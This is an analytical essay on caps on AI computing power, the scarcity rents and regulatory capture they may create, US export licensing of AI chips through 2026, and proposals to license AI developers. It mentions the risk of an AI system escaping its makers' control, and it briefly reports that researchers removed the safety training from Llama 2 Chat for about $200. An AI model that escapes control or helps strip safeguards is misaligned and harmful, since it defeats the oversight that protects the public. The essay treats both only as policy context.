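# Limits on AI Computing Power and Research, and the Charge That They Create State-Run Scarcity

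## How a limit on computing power creates scarcity, income and control

Limits on AI computing power are laws that cap how much computation people may use to build or run artificial intelligence, or that require official permission above a certain amount. Governments already have mild versions of these laws. Researchers and campaigners have proposed much stricter ones. Some would halt the largest AI projects worldwide and ban research that makes AI more capable on the same machines.

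Supporters mostly want to prevent a catastrophe, such as an AI system that escapes its makers' control or one that helps somebody design a pathogen. They doubt that a government can wait for the harm and then punish it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the full case for governing AI through its hardware. It argues that rules on use alone come too late, because a finished model needs little hardware to run, thieves can steal it, and copies can spread to people no regulator can find. Supporters also reply to worries about concentrated power that, without public control, a few companies may outbid everybody else for chips, build systems that do most of the world's valuable work, and hold a power that no voter gave them.

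Critics reply that a limit gives this power to the people who write and administer it. Computing power is becoming an input to nearly everything, so whoever rations it can decide which firms grow and which research happens. The officials will need advice from experts at the firms with the largest systems, and those firms will soon have good reasons to keep the limit. On this view, the state creates a shortage that a small group manages, and the danger of catastrophe can be used to justify the limit indefinitely.

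### Why regulators reach for chips

AI engineers call computing power "compute" and count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A training run is the long calculation that adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a large amount of data. The size of the run is the total FLOP it takes.

Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, performs at most 990 trillion operations a second, and Sastry and colleagues assume that a real training run achieves 30% of that. At that rate, training GPT-4 would take 18.7 million hours on one H100, or about 39 days on 20,000 of them. At the cloud price they use, $5.60 per chip per hour, the run would cost a little over $100 million.

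Developers pay such bills because more compute has reliably produced better models. The compute used for notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

Four features make chips easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. They are detectable, because a large cluster draws tens of megawatts and fills a building the size of several football fields. They are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else, and two people cannot use the same computing power at once. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the United States failed when it tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Chips are also countable, unlike talent, and very few suppliers make them. When Sastry and colleagues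 wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depended on, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips (GPUs), the type that most AI runs on. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four features and algorithms "low" on the first two, which would make a ban on research harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

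Sastry and colleagues also make much of the case against their own idea. Monitoring who computes what can expose private lives and trade secrets. Digital industries grew fast partly because nobody needed permission to compute, and a threshold that now covers only the largest companies may reach ordinary firms as everyone's usage rises. Central authority over compute also means central control over "an increasingly crucial economic and political resource", which companies may try to capture. The shorter summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, adds that officials could find new opportunities for corruption, and concedes that "some things are better ungoverned". Several contributors to the full paper worked at OpenAI, and the summary calls suspicion about this healthy.

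Control through hardware may not keep working. Better algorithms reach the same level of ability with fewer FLOP each year. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, took under 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-4-class models needed. Researchers used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights anyone could download. Buyers cut off from chips smuggle them, rent them abroad or start building their own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models at any given time will still need enormous clusters, as long as greater scale keeps improving performance. That is a reasonable answer if the danger comes from the most capable models. It does little to address the danger from models at a fixed level of ability, because reaching that level takes less computing power every year.

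The proposed guardrails would exempt consumer hardware, protect privacy, reserve these controls for harms large enough to justify acting in advance, require regular review of the thresholds, and add safeguards such as judicial review. These are recommendations, so a government can adopt the controls without them.

### What a cap does to a market

Suppose that buyers of compute will pay a price P = 100 − Q, where Q is the quantity on sale, and that each unit costs 20 to supply. With no limit, sellers compete the price down to 20 and buyers take 80 units. If the government caps the total at 50 units, buyers bid against each other until the price reaches 100 − 50 = 50. Each unit then sells for 30 more than it costs, which comes to 1,500 across the 50 units. Economists call this income above cost a scarcity rent, because it arises only when a limit keeps supply below what buyers would otherwise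 purchase.

The other 30 units are never produced. Their would-be buyers valued them at between 50 and 20, with an average of 35. That is 15 above cost, so 30 × 15 = 450 of value is lost. Buyers as a group are worse off by 1,950, which consists of this 450 and 1,500 that passes to somebody else.

The cap could still be justified. If each unit of compute also imposed an expected harm of 30 on bystanders, the 30 units the cap prevents would have done 900 of harm and yielded 450 of benefit, so the cap would leave society 450 better off. Supporters make this argument, which depends entirely on the estimate of harm. Even a cap set at exactly the right level would create the 1,500 in income, which someone has to receive.

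| How the government holds supply to 50 | Who receives the 1,500 | Value lost, before counting any harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Gives permits free to existing firms | Those firms | 450 |
| Auctions permits | The treasury | 450 |
| Sets no cap and taxes each unit 30 | The treasury | 450 |
| Lets officials choose while firms lobby | The winners, less whatever all the rivals spent | 450 to 1,950 |

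Free permits do not make compute cheaper for its users. The price is 50 in every row because that is the price at which demand falls to match the supply. The rows differ in who keeps the extra revenue. An auction and a tax give the same result here only because the government knows the demand curve. If it misjudges demand, a cap still fixes the quantity but the price can change, while a tax fixes the price and the quantity can change.

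The lobbying row reflects an argument by Gordon Tullock, an American economist. Before 1967 economists generally counted only the lost 450 as waste, because they saw the 1,500 as a transfer from some people to others. Arnold Harberger had used that method to estimate the loss from monopoly in the United States at about 0.1% of national product, according to Econlib, an online economics library. Tullock pointed out that people spend money and effort to win such privileges, and that lawyers and lobbyists could have produced something else.

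How much of the rent is wasted depends on the contest. Tollison (2012), in *The economic theory of rent seeking*, explains the extreme case, which Richard Posner worked out in 1975. Ten rivals with equal chances at a $100,000 prize will each spend $10,000 to win it, so together they spend as much as the prize is worth. Tollison thinks partial waste is more realistic, partly because contests often have few entrants. Suppose two firms compete for the 1,500 and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total lobbying spending. Each then does best by spending 375, so they waste 750 between them and the winner clears 1,125. Few companies train the most capable AI models, so a contest over compute permits would probably waste a smaller share of the rent than Posner's contest and leave its winners with more.

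### What licence systems have done elsewhere

Economists took the term "rent-seeking" from Anne Krueger's 1974 paper *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, which described how firms competed for import licences under different rationing rules. Where officials handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms built capacity they had no use for. Where every applicant got the same fraction of what it asked for, too many small importers entered the trade. Where officials decided case by case, businesses moved to the capital, paid bribes, and hired officials' relatives or the officials themselves after retirement. As in the first case, an AI computing quota based on the size of a firm's data centres would reward a rush to build them before the cut-off date.

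Krueger estimated that rents from government controls in India in 1964 were 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3% of national income, with about 70% coming from import licences. For Turkey in 1968, she estimated rents from import licences alone at about 15% of national product. These often-quoted figures are rough. The Turkish estimate uses a sample of goods that cost 1,443 million lira to land and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. Krueger allowed wholesalers a normal markup of 50% and treated the remaining 1,404 million as the value of the licences. Assuming a markup of 100% would cut that value by about half.

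As Krueger noted, the rents also measure waste only if people spend that much pursuing them. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) assumed that they do, counted controls on capital, goods and labour as well as trade, and put the total at 30 to 45% of India's national product. These estimates show that licence rents can be very large, but they vary too much with their assumptions to predict the size of the rents from a limit on AI chips.

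Tollison classes a bribe as a transfer, which uses up nothing. Krueger argues that bribes still lead to waste, because people spend years getting the right degree and waiting for an opening in a government post where they can collect them. She also argues that a government that restricts who may compete for licences visibly favours some people, while one that lets everybody compete causes waste. When citizens think that success depends on connections, they lose faith in markets and ask for more controls, which create more rents.

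In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves it. His best example was the American quota on imported oil, which was justified as national defence and cost consumers about $5 billion a year. A tariff would have protected domestic producers equally well and left the profit with the treasury, but the government gave the quotas to refiners for free. Stigler also noted that this strategy fails when a limit can't be enforced, as with the supply of domestic servants. The supply of chips is much easier to restrict, and the features that attract safety regulators to chips would also make a chip quota valuable to its holders.

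Stigler's theory has weaknesses. His table of oil quotas shows the smallest refiners receiving 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%, so political allocation does not simply reward size. Cary Coglianese argues in ProMarket that Stigler's "as a rule" is far too strong, and that the United States abolished much of this sort of regulation, including in trucking and airlines, within about fifteen years of the article. Readers have come to treat Stigler as the source of the idea of regulatory capture, but the phrase appears nowhere in his article, according to Carrigan and Coglianese in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

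For safety rules, a milder version by the economist Sam Peltzman seems more accurate. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his view that a rule can do good on balance and still favour big firms, because they can more easily afford the fixed cost of compliance. Drug approval in the United States works this way, and so did the bank reforms of 2010, after which many small banks left the business.

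### Three different limits

Much of the argument about AI limits goes wrong because people use one word for different rules.

A per-run ceiling forbids any training run above a set amount of compute, such as 10²⁶ FLOP. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, would impose a strict ceiling worldwide. Such a rule takes no chips off the market. It may even make them cheaper by removing one reason to build giant clusters, although developers could still use the same chips to run models for customers, which already takes more compute than training. The rule makes models above the ceiling scarce, and anyone who trained one beforehand and may keep selling it collects the extra profit from that scarcity.

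A ceiling on total chips limits how many a firm, a country or the world may make or own. The worked example uses this limit, the only one of the three that directly raises the price of chips. Heim and colleagues mention a milder measure, a large government reserve of compute that could be used to adjust how much is available to the economy, and so the pace of AI progress. The reserve would work a little like a central bank for chips, and would raise the same question of who governs it.

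A ban on research restricts what people may study or publish. It does not change the supply of chips, but it can raise demand for them by blocking more efficient methods that would reduce the FLOP each task needs. Enforcing the ban requires monitoring people and papers instead of buildings.

### Compute is scarce already

Computing power has been scarce in 2026 even without a cap, although critics sometimes write as if it would be plentiful. An H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*, while on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributed the shortage to soaring demand for AI coding tools and open models, and to newly funded AI companies seeking chips. On-demand prices for several newer chips rose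 another 9 to 15% between August and December, according to *AI GPU Rental Market Trends* (2026) from Thunder Compute, which itself rents out chips.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Those figures are hard to reconcile with the 2024 remark by Sastry and colleagues that control over computation was "fairly widely distributed". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* shows that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute from companies like these five, and that Chinese firms own just over 5% of the total. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2023 in *What is “compute”, and why does it matter?* that this concentration already let dominant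 firms extract rents from everyone who depends on them. Use is somewhat less concentrated at the top. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half.

So a cap would apply to a market where sellers already earn rents. Suppose the factories in the worked example can make only 60 units this year. The price is already 40, and sellers already collect 1,200 above cost. A cap of 70 changes nothing, and a cap of 50 raises the price by only a quarter. The important difference comes later, because a private shortage gives companies a financial reason to end it, while a legal cap forbids them from doing so. When something that costs 20 to make sells for 40, companies have reason to build more factories, even if new ones take years. A cap also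 puts one authority in place of the five large owners who now compete, at least some of the time, for the same customers.

### The critics' argument in five links

Critics usually present their case as a single argument that a safety rule will become a permanent cartel. The argument contains five separate claims, and evidence could contradict any of them. A limit that avoids one criticism may still face another. For example, auctioning permits under a cap keeps insiders from capturing the economic rent, but inspectors can still expand their powers.

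1. The limit binds. Somebody wants more chips, or a bigger training run, than the rule allows. Where people can trade permits, the price gives it away, because a permit that sells for nothing restrains nobody. A ceiling far above anything that firms can build has no effect at first, though growth may carry them up to it.

2. Someone gains discretion over it. An official or a committee decides case by case who may proceed. A published number that applies to everyone leaves much less room for this, and so does a sale to the highest bidder. The places to look are the legal text and the record of approvals and refusals.

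3. Insiders collect the rent. The 1,500 goes to established firms, their advisers or friendly officials. Auction money in the treasury would count against this claim, and so would a rule that costs the largest firms more than it earns them.

4. Enforcement spreads. As algorithms improve, a regulator who wants to keep the same ability out of reach has to lower the ceiling, then inspect smaller clusters, and perhaps in the end watch code and the people who write it. Some of that would be an honest response to a danger that really had become cheaper to produce. The claim is stronger where the powers grow and the evidence of danger does not.

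5. The limit outlives its reason. People who hold a rent will spend part of it on keeping it, which Tollison calls rent protection. Some of them will have paid full price for their position, like the buyer of a second-hand taxi permit, and will have a real grievance if the government abolishes it. American trucking and airlines show that such limits can end anyway. It should matter whether the law carries an expiry date, and whether officials must act to renew the limit or to remove it.

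## United States export licences for AI chips

The United States already rations AI chips, but only to buyers abroad. An American company may buy as many as it can afford, while a company in Shanghai needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). For the best chips, BIS applies a "presumption of denial", and in practice it refuses the licence. In 2025 the government also came within days of enforcing numerical quotas on most other countries.

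The export controls are mainly meant to keep China's armed forces and intelligence services from having the best AI. They do not stop an American firm from training a dangerous model, so their record is poor evidence on whether a compute cap would prevent a catastrophe. It is better evidence of how officials and companies act once a government decides who gets chips.

American export law applies even to chips that have never been in the United States. TSMC uses American software and technology to make Nvidia's processors, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over foreign products made that way.

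### From China to almost everywhere

BIS imposed the first controls in October 2022, on advanced chips and the machines that make them. It feared that foreign militaries would use AI to plan faster and run electronic warfare, and that security services would use it to track citizens. A year later, BIS (2023) tightened the rules to slow China's military modernisation further. It began requiring licences for exports to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company operated.

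Chinese companies then bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, or rented computing power from data centres there. So in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, but exempted destinations that officials trusted.

There were three tiers. Eighteen allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and the other countries under an American arms embargo could buy practically nothing. The remaining countries, about 150 according to Brookings (2025), got a quota. Israel, Switzerland, India and Poland were in this middle tier, as was Yemen.

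### How the quotas worked

BIS measured the quotas in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Each middle-tier country, whether India or Iceland, could import a total of 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the price of that many H100s at roughly $1.25 billion.

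*Computational Resource Control*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, argued that the quota might be worth only 25,000 H100s, because Nvidia advertises twice the speed for calculations that skip unnecessary data. Six weeks after BIS published the quota, specialists disagreed by a factor of two about its size. A later BIS rule points to the larger number. It lists the H200, which does arithmetic at the same rate as the H100, as falling below 21,000 TPP, while IDSA's method would put it above 31,000.

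Until a country reached its quota, BIS would presume that each licence application deserved approval. After that it would refuse them, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). But buyers had several other ways to get chips:

| Route into a middle-tier country | Amount allowed | In H100s | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|---|
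| Ordinary licence | 790 million TPP per country, 2025–27 | 50,000 | One licence per application |
| Small orders | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | 1,700 | None, but BIS must be told |
| "National" data-centre operator | 633 million TPP per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | One authorisation per country |
| "Universal" operator, based in the US or an allied country | At most 7% of the company's computing power in any one middle-tier country, and 25% outside the US and allies | Depends on the company | One authorisation for all countries |

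Only the first route, ordinary licences, used up a country's quota. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company that buys chips under ordinary licences and then becomes an approved national operator. From that day, its chips count against its own allowance instead of the country's. A country could therefore have more than its quota of 50,000 chips. One approved company could install more than six times that number by the end of 2027. A government could also double its country's quota by signing an agreement with Washington, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules.

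The value therefore lay in the authorisation, and officials had wide discretion over granting it. Applicants had to satisfy the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. A universal operator had to meet 19 requirements, ranging from staff vetting to the disposal of old hardware. A national operator also had to show that it was cutting Chinese suppliers out of its supply chain, which was expensive for companies that had installed a lot of cheap Chinese networking equipment.

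A quota of 50,000 H100s' worth of TPP allows the same amount of computing whichever chips fill it. CSIS's complaint that the quota would shrink, because it covers only about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips or 13,000 GB300s, is therefore misleading. But if the largest training runs keep doubling every six months, as they did for over a decade, a fixed stock of compute will halve relative to them every six months. BIS intended a similar lag, and set the company allowances to keep approved foreign operators about a year behind the cluster sizes needed for the most advanced models.

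### Who would have gained

The quota would not have mattered soon for most countries. India, for example, was planning a supercomputer with 10,000 chips. But CSIS expected Malaysia's data centres to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of that suited to Nvidia's best chips. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per installed H100, that half could power over a million H100s, more than twenty times the national quota.

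The 7% rule favoured companies that were already large at home. A firm with a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, while a firm with 200,000 could put only 14,000 there. Krueger's Indian import licences similarly gave bigger factories bigger allowances. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, probably more than its 7% would permit, and one of its executives attacked the rule in a series of blog posts. Its largest American rivals had less to fear, since more than three-quarters of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and allied countries. American operators also had to keep half of their computing power at home. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) points out that export rules had never before dictated where companies kept their computers.

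None of this came into force. On 12 May 2025, three days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Framework. It told enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Chip companies and allied governments had protested. The reversal is evidence against the idea that a quota, once written, is permanent, but it is weak evidence because nobody had yet earned money from the quota or paid for a place under it.

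### The January 2026 rule

The next change loosened the controls on China itself. In late 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip though no longer Nvidia's best. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) links the decision to months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

BIS set out the terms in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. For chips below 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. To qualify, an exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that American buyers need. For each chip model, the total computing power sent to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received since the model's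 launch. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of any remote users in eight countries, including China and Russia. An independent American laboratory must then test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.

The first two conditions gave American customers priority, which was valuable in a year when cloud companies had sold out of on-demand chips.

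An exporter that meets every condition qualifies only for a review, and BIS can still refuse the licence. BIS can also disqualify a testing laboratory "at any time and for any reason". It wrote the rule without asking for public comment, as export-control law allows.

Licensing decisions are normally confidential, so outsiders can rarely check how officials use this freedom, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the records in November 2026. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that by 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had requested. Some of the approved buyers, including Alibaba and Tencent, are on the Pentagon's list of companies with ties to the Chinese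 military.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each got 75,000 Nvidia chips, and AMD got approval to sell 75,000 to each of four buyers, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The seven identical round numbers look like a ceiling that officials had chosen, but the published rule doesn't contain one. The same records show that approvals began in December 2025, a month before BIS published the conditions.

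### The government's cut

The government has also tried to take a share of the sales, first with the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the 2023 limits. The government blocked the chip in April 2025 and relented that summer. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15% or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

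The obvious objection to charging Nvidia a fixed percentage of its sales is the Constitution's rule that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it rose with the value of the cargo, which made it a tax and not a fee for a service. A percentage of sales looks very similar. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The best reply is that Nvidia agreed to pay in exchange for licences the government was free to refuse, but the same reasoning would let a licensing office extract many other "voluntary" payments.

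The H200 arrangement set the charge at 25% and gave it a different legal form, an import tariff. A presidential proclamation in January 2026 imposed the tariff on certain advanced chips under a 1962 law on imports and national security, and exempted chips meant for American data centres. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States and requires the laboratory tests to take place there. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States, where the tariff applies, instead of shipping them directly from Taiwan to China. The Constitution allows duties on imports, so the 25% charge has a stronger legal basis than the 15% one. A court could still decide that a duty on goods imported only to be re-exported is in effect an export tax. Nvidia is the obvious party to bring that case, but it has little reason to sue the government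 that decides on its next licence.

Neither scheme seems to have raised much by the industry's standards. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter after the 15% deal, which would have raised about $7.5 million. Under the later arrangement, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. A 25% duty on those sales would be $600 million, if customs valued the chips at their sale price. Nvidia then stopped shipping them, and its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales.

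Whether the US government collected a scarcity rent this way depends on what Chinese buyers paid. Suppose an H200 sells for $25,000 in America, but Chinese companies pay $32,000 because they cannot get enough of them. The extra $7,000 is scarcity rent, and a 25% duty on the American price takes $6,250 of it. If Chinese buyers also pay $25,000, there is no scarcity rent, and the $6,250 comes out of Nvidia's usual profit on the chip.

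By late 2026, Chinese import approval had become harder to get than an American export licence. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each, far below the 75,000 that Washington had approved for some of them. Neither government would have been collecting much scarcity rent on the stored chips.

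The government fixed its share at 25% in advance and officials chose the buyers by name, so any rent above that share stayed with Nvidia or its customers. An auction would have given the treasury the whole rent. The record so far doesn't support critics' worry that the income gives Washington a reason to approve dangerous sales. Officials approved a quarter of the chips that companies requested, then tightened the rules again in November.

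### Smuggling and the price of a banned chip

The clearest sign of a rent is the price of chips that nobody may sell to China. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese distributors were selling racks of eight B200s for about 50% more than similar products cost in the United States. It estimated that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors had reached China in the previous three months.

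Some of that 50% covered the cost of middlemen and the risk of prison, which is the kind of waste Tullock had in mind. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty.

The largest suspected case of chip diversion is still open. American investigators suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after the department asked for its sales records. Huang resigned in November 2026, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

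The affair also revealed a disagreement inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Megaspeed. Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If so, officials postponed a security measure for trade diplomacy. A president may reasonably make that trade-off, but the published rules do not list it among their criteria.

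### What holds in late 2026

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and mainly covers rented computing power. Until then, a Chinese company that could not lawfully import advanced chips could often use them in a Malaysian data centre. Exporters now need a licence for such chips if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. This threshold equals about 760 H100s and applies to the combined total across linked sites. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence.

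The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, subject to reporting. As in 2025, an American cloud company can build in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule formally removed most of the Diffusion Framework from the regulations, eighteen months after the government dropped its plan to enforce it.

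BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The people who decide who gets chips can evidently change without a change in the law.

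### Have the controls worked?

Defenders of the licences can point out that Chinese firms own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, on Epoch AI's estimate, although China has some of the world's largest technology companies. If compute decides who builds the most capable systems, the United States has a large lead, and it would be odd to give that up for a few billion dollars a quarter. Defenders can also cite Megaspeed and TikTok's parent, ByteDance, which CSIS expected to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian data-centre capacity by 2027. A ban that covered only shipments to China would leave a very large gap, which is a decent reason for having extended the rules to other countries.

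It is harder to say how much of the lead comes from the chip licences, because separate controls on chipmaking machines also hold back China's own factories, and Beijing has chosen to keep out hundreds of thousands of H200s.

Critics see that choice as the main drawback. Brookings warned in January 2025 that quotas would push countries to build computing industries without American parts, and Reuters reports that Beijing is restricting the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. But China did this when it could buy the chips. After four years of controls, its government has probably concluded that Washington can cut off supply at any time, and a more generous licence does not change that conclusion. CSIS expected some middle-tier countries to conclude the same. It also noted that the Framework controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open-weight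 ones, which gave those countries a reason to prefer open models, where Chinese developers are strong.

Nvidia and AMD asked to sell about 2.5 million more chips than BIS approved. At $25,000 each, the price CSIS assumed for an H100, those chips would have brought in over $60 billion. The actual loss in sales must be much smaller, because Beijing was refusing entry to chips that already had American licences.

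The complaint about discretion is the best supported. The 2018 Act directs BIS to make rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". Since January 2025 the government has published a worldwide quota system and dropped it just before the deadline, blocked exports of one chip and then allowed them for a percentage of the revenue, allowed exports of a better chip, and extended licensing to five more countries. Tom's Hardware's *America’s AI chip rules keep changing* argues that this uncertainty harms the rest of the world. In October 2026, someone planning a data centre in Brazil could not have predicted that BIS would soon require a licence for the chips.

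Some members of Congress want to reduce this discretion. Senate bills would let Congress review licences for sales to China and have the Commerce Department track where AI chips go. This tracking is similar to, but more limited than, the chip registration in AI 2040's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China. Many of the lawmakers behind such bills think the controls are too loose.

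## Licences for AI developers and government control of model releases

No American law requires a company to get permission before it trains or sells an AI model. In 2023 several people who ran or advised AI companies asked Congress for such a law, but Congress didn't pass one. In June 2026 the government forced a leading model off the market anyway, using export powers like those it uses on chips.

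Licensing AI developers would make permission to develop AI scarce without restricting the supply of computing power. Licence holders would receive any extra profit from that scarcity, and the officials who granted licences would decide who could compete with them.

### The 2023 proposals

The best-known request for licensing came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. On 16 May 2023 he proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licences of companies that broke safety standards. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for such a system, quotes similar testimony from Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND. It also describes a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican. Their framework would require licensed developers to test models before release,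 manage their risks and report harmful incidents, and would let regulators audit licence applicants.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) gave the fullest early account of what a licence might require. Its 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although not all contributors endorsed every claim. The paper gives three reasons for treating the most capable models differently from other software: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse of a model on general sale is hard to prevent, and copies can spread quickly.

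Anderljung and colleagues distinguished two kinds of licence. A deployment licence would work like drug approval, so a company could build a model freely but would have to show that it met safety standards before releasing it widely. A development licence would apply earlier, because thieves could steal a model, or the company could use it internally, before its release. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run. The closest precedents they found were the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the American registration system for people who handle dangerous pathogens.

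They were more cautious than Altman. They thought licences might be excessive for 2023 models, and justified only if there was evidence of large-scale danger and milder rules looked inadequate. They also expected regulatory capture to be a problem, because a regulator that knows much less than the companies it supervises tends to depend on them. To limit this, they suggested independent experts, staff rotation, and a waiting period before officials could take industry jobs. They wanted subsidies to help small developers comply, and conceded that even an expert regulator can strengthen incumbents.

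Most of these remedies concern the regulator's staff. They would do little to reduce the scarcity rent, because a licence that keeps competitors out is valuable to its holder even if every official is honest. Subsidies for new entrants would help reduce it, but only if those entrants could get a licence.

### What the critics objected to

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They expected that as training got cheaper, people without a licence would soon be able to build equally capable models, and a regulator would struggle to find them. Law-abiding companies would still have to comply, which would leave the legal market to a few large developers. Thousands of products would then depend on the same few models and share their flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred defences that work no matter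 who built the model.

Supporters can reply that a delay is worth having. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* estimated that open-weight models would match Anthropic's most powerful systems in 6 to 12 months. If one of those systems can find serious flaws in widely used software, six months is long enough to repair many of them, provided the software's maintainers can use the system. But this reply doesn't answer the objection about concentration, and it implies that the licence will need replacing fairly soon.

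Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, published a long rebuttal to Anderljung and colleagues, who had thanked him for feedback. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer, whose maker can't guarantee that every buyer will use it well. He argued that a regulator who demanded such a guarantee would end up restricting who could have the full model. Employees of licensed companies and officials with power over those companies would use the unrestricted version, while everyone else would get a filtered one. If the models are as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, this would give the insiders enormous power, and ambitious people would fight to join them. Howard wanted laws against harmful uses instead.

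This argument is better than the usual complaint about red tape because it gets stronger as AI improves. But openness also gives the full model to anyone who wants to use it for an attack, and a law against harmful uses may punish the attacker only afterwards. The gap between insiders and outsiders can also exist without a licence, because a company can keep its best model for itself or for chosen customers, as Anthropic did in 2026.

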